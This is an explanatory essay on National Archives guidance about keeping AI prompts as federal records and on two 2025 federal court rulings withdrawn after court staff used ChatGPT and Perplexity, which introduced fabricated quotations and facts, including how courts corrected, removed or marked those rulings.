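In August 2026 the National Archives, which oversees federal record-keeping, told agencies which AI materials they must keep. Its *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* states that using an AI platform does not by itself create a federal record. An agency should consider whether it relied on the material to make a decision, used it for official business, shared it with others or put it into its own systems.

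The guidance is based on the law's definition of a federal record, which covers information only if an agency makes or receives it in the course of public business *and* it is worth preserving, for example as evidence of a decision. Rough notes that an employee never shares or relies on have long fallen outside the definition, and the guidance treats AI prompts for "personal convenience" the same way. There is also a practical argument for excluding these prompts, although the memo doesn't rely on it. *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* (Will, 2026) reports that more than 3.4 million people across the government were using AI through its purchasing deals in May. Keeping every request to shorten an email would make important records hard to find among millions of trivial ones.

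Fox's spreadsheet would clearly qualify as a record under this guidance, because he saved it, shared it and used it to select grants. If he had only read ChatGPT's answers on a screen, their status would be less clear. He would still have relied on them in a decision, which counts in favor of keeping them. But the National Archives also advises that an agency has not necessarily "received" material just because it is on a platform such as ChatGPT. Agencies may also destroy some "intermediary" records once they have created the next record, and an official might argue that the answers were only a step towards the final list. That argument should fail, because the answers were the only explanation for many of the cancellations, but the answers could be gone before anyone made it.

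Ramzanali and Mullins (2026) argue in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances* that agencies shield their decisions from oversight if they fail to create records of their use of AI. The NEH case supports their argument. Each agency decides for itself what counts as a record, and the employee who wrote a prompt may be the only person who knows that it influenced a decision. A lawsuit creates a separate duty to preserve evidence, but the first lawsuit over the grants came a month after the terminations.

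The comparison with rough notes also has limits. Notes help an employee think, and a court can still ask the employee for reasons. When an employee adopts a chatbot's answer without checking it, as Fox apparently did, that answer may be the only reason for the decision.

A narrower rule would meet most of the objection without requiring agencies to keep everything. When an official relies on an AI answer to decide about a particular person or grant, the agency could save the prompt, the answer and the model's name in the file for that decision. The National Archives already suggests something similar for public records requests, where an agency may require staff to keep the prompts they used to search for documents. Under the narrower rule, the NEH would have had to keep about 1,160 short answers, which contain less text in total than most novels.

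## Two court rulings withdrawn after staff used AI

The NEH grantees won partly because Judge McMahon made the government produce its records. In July 2025, two other federal judges removed rulings from the public record after lawyers complained that the rulings contained false quotations and other invented details. Each judge later confirmed that a staff member had used an AI tool.

On June 30, Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey refused to dismiss a lawsuit by investors in the drug company CorMedix, who said it had misled them about its chances of getting a product approved. On July 20, Judge Henry Wingate in Mississippi issued a temporary restraining order, an emergency measure that blocked parts of a state law against DEI programs in public schools and universities.

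### How unchecked drafts became rulings

The judges explained themselves in October, after Senator Chuck Grassley, chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked whether they had used AI. Neals (2025) wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission and without telling anyone. His chambers and the intern's law school both prohibited this, but Neals had told his staff about his ban only in person. He has since put it in writing.

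In his letter, Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to "synthesize publicly available information on the docket", the court's list of everything filed in a case. He mentioned no rule against this, so using the tool may not itself have been unauthorized. The clearer breach was issuing an unchecked draft as a court order.

Both judges said that every draft normally goes through several levels of review, including software that checks citations, and that an early draft had skipped this process. Their letters describe the mistake in almost the same words, so they probably share some drafting and are not independent accounts. Neither letter explains who filed the draft, whether the judge had read it, or whether anyone kept the prompts, which were important evidence in the NEH case.

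Wingate now requires a second law clerk to review every draft, and staff must attach printouts of all the cited cases. The printouts should expose any cases that don't exist, but they would have caught few of the reported errors in his own order. Those errors mostly concerned the parties, the evidence and the wording of the state law, so the second clerk's check against the case file probably matters more.

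The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) told Grassley that it had issued interim AI guidance on July 31. The guidance recommends that court staff verify everything an AI tool produces and consider whether to disclose its use.

### Copies of the CorMedix opinion

CorMedix's lawyers listed the errors in a letter on July 22. According to the ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes*, the opinion misstated the outcomes of three earlier cases and attributed quotations to decisions that did not contain them. It also attributed statements to CorMedix and its chief executive that they had not made, such as a claim that the company had "resolved all issues related to manufacturing".

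By then, investors suing a different drug company, Outlook Therapeutics, had submitted the opinion to their own court as supporting authority. Outlook's lawyers, who had a strong reason to read it closely, pointed out some of the errors, and the investors' lawyers said they would withdraw it. CorMedix's lawyers mentioned that dispute in their letter, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *Federal Judge Withdraws Opinion* (2025) quotes. The opinion's use in the second case therefore helped expose its errors. There is no sign that the judge in the Outlook case relied on it.

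Neals withdrew the opinion on July 23, after 23 days. His letter said the withdrawal had avoided "any irreparable harm to litigants or counsel". That seems broadly right, but the Grabar Law Office (2025) had already cited the opinion in a July 7 press release that invited CorMedix shareholders to get in touch about possible claims. The release is still online and doesn't mention the withdrawal. Its main point became true again on August 19, when Neals issued a new opinion that also refused to dismiss the suit.

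In both courts, the losing side found the errors. The winning side has little reason to look for them, and a person without a lawyer may not know how. After the judges' letters came out, The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations* (2025) advised litigants to check every decision that goes against them for invented material, because checking costs less than an appeal.

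### The dispute over the Mississippi docket

On July 22, Mississippi's attorney general asked Wingate to correct his order, and the plaintiffs did not object. Wingate replaced it the next day, so the original stood for three days. The replacement still blocked the law. It was stamped as filed on July 20, although Wingate had signed it on July 22, according to the ABA Journal's *After second federal judge withdraws error-riddled ruling, litigants seek explanation*. The website Abusive Discretion reports that the replacement still cited a 1974 appeals court case that nobody could find.

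Wingate also took the original off the public docket. On July 28 the state asked him to put it back and explain the errors. It argued that news reports had repeated false statements from the order, and that the confusion would be hard to clear up without the original. One such report, iNFOnews' *Mississippi judge pauses the state's ban on DEI programs in schools*, repeats the order's claim that Jackson State University had told its faculty not to discuss gender theory or systemic racism. The state said that neither the evidence nor the complaint supported this claim. Vance and Bose (2025) reported in *Did federal judge use AI to write order?* that the state also wanted a complete record for the appeals court.

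Wingate refused on August 1. The ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations, parties* reports that he called the mistakes clerical and relied on a rule that lets judges correct clerical errors and oversights. He later told Grassley that he had meant a failure to check facts rather than an error in legal reasoning. But the invented instructions at Jackson State were part of the reasoning, because a court considering a restraining order must consider whether the plaintiffs will suffer irreparable harm without it, and the order cited the supposed instructions as an effect the law was already having.

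Grassley asked both judges to restore the original rulings, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*. Wingate declined and Neals defended the removal, each saying he did not want people, especially those without lawyers, to cite a flawed ruling. The worry is reasonable. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a database of 1,058 American cases in which litigants or lawyers misused AI in court filings, and about 60% involved people representing themselves.

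Removing a ruling does little about copies people have already made, however, and it makes those copies harder to check. It can also hide which order was in force. The July 20 order named two education officials whom nobody had sued. If the plaintiffs had accused one of them of defying it on July 21, a court would have needed the text in force that day, and the backdated replacement would have been misleading.

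The clerk's office in each court keeps a copy of the original ruling for as long as its retention rules require. The Mississippi order is also attached to a later motion, where the public can read it if they know to look there.

### Marking an error instead of removing it

Courts and legal publishers can keep false material visible while warning people not to rely on it. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York judge in 2023 penalized lawyers who had cited nonexistent cases. He attached one of the fake cases, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, to his opinion, with a watermark forbidding anyone to cite it as authority. UNC Law Library reports that Westlaw and Lexis, the main American legal databases, at first loaded the fake case as ordinary text and added links, some of them to other fake cases. Within days they replaced the text with an image and added a warning.

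By June 2026 other courts had cited the *Mata* opinion more than 260 times, but only one had cited *Varghese*, in a decision about the dangers of invented cases. This suggests that readers can see an error without relying on it if the warning is on the document itself. But *Varghese* is unusually notorious, so the result doesn't prove that a label would always work. A false description of a real case, like those in the CorMedix opinion, would be easier to repeat by accident.

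Neither database company appears to have said what it did with the two withdrawn rulings. Westlaw's current notice says that unverified citations probably came from AI tools used by a party or a lawyer and "are not attributable to the Court". That would be wrong for these rulings, because the court had issued the errors as its own.

The judges' corrections are brief. In a footnote to his new opinion, *Levon v. CorMedix Inc* (2025), Neals wrote that the court had "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft opinion" and withdrawn it. In a later injunction, Wingate called his replacement order "revised" and "corrected". Neither document mentions AI or identifies the false statements, so someone who had relied on the original ruling would not know what to recheck. Wingate told Grassley that no policy covers how to mark a ruling changed in substance. A better correction would leave the old text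 in place with "withdrawn" on every page, link it to the new ruling, and list the passages that were wrong.

### Is a second ruling independent of the first?

Wingate presented his replacement order as a correction and signed it on the day the state complained, so it was the same decision with errors taken out. Neals's replacement looks more like a fresh start, because he withdrew his first opinion altogether and issued a new 60-page one four weeks later. He still decided the motion on the same written arguments, without a hearing, and reached the same result.

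The matching result proves little either way. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true, and the investors' complaint had not changed. CorMedix's lawyers had told Neals that they were not asking him to reconsider his decision, and they may have expected to lose again.

But the errors in the June opinion tended to favor investors. It described three cases as helping investors when the court had ruled for the company in each, and its invented quotations from earlier decisions leaned the same way. If Neals decided after reading the draft, he did so with a false picture of the law. If he had already decided and the intern was only looking for support, the errors may have changed only the explanation. His letter doesn't make clear which happened. He does call the June text a draft and the August text the final opinion, which suggests that the second was based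 on the first, much as a replacement model may start from the old model's weights.

Some evidence suggests that the court did recheck its work. The August opinion still cites two of the three misdescribed cases, but one for the rule that silence is fraud only if the company had a duty to speak, and the other as an example of how to present a long list of disputed statements. Outsiders could learn more by comparing the two opinions passage by passage, which is another reason to keep the first one available. A dated note of the judge's view from before the intern's research, or the version history of the August draft, would be better evidence, but judges rarely release such material. Nobody asks a judge to show that a withdrawn draft did not influence the new ruling, although prosecutors who claim an independent source for their evidence have to show that they had one.

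Wingate's next ruling was arguably more independent. In August he held a two-day hearing where three witnesses testified and the state could question them. On August 18 he granted a preliminary injunction, which blocks a law until the case is decided. He wrote in *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Mississippi, 2025) that the testimony strengthened his view that enforcing the law would injure teachers and students.

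But the injunction also relies on the temporary order, citing it for the legal test and for the judge's finding that the plaintiffs had standing, meaning enough of a stake in the dispute to sue. Both citations are to document 51 on the docket, the entry whose text he had swapped, though elsewhere the injunction seems to give the corrected order's number as 53. He presumably meant the corrected text, but a reader can't tell from the injunction which version he was affirming. The difference matters because an order that named the wrong plaintiffs was especially likely to be wrong about standing.

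### The appeals court's ruling in 2026

The Mississippi case is now the better documented of the two. On October 22, 2026, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, threw out the injunction and ordered a different judge to take over. Arrington (2026), in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*, reports the court's finding that Wingate's order rested partly on things that did not exist. The temporary order had named 11 plaintiffs who were never in the case, including the Mississippi Library Association. Chastain (2026), in *‘Botch Job’*, an article on a conservative legal site, quotes the court's complaint about "sloppy edicts based on falsehoods and fabrications". The plural "edicts" suggests that the court was criticizing more than the July order.

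Reassigning the case to a new judge is the most convincing way to make a second decision independent, and the state had asked for it. A new judge has no earlier ruling to defend and can decide from the evidence without starting from the faulty text. But the reassignment came 15 months after the faulty order. The injunction had blocked parts of the law for 14 of those months, and the state can now enforce them while the case continues. The teachers, students and parents who sued have lost that protection for now. However much the fabrications influenced the appeals court's decision, they came from Wingate's chambers, not from the plaintiffs.
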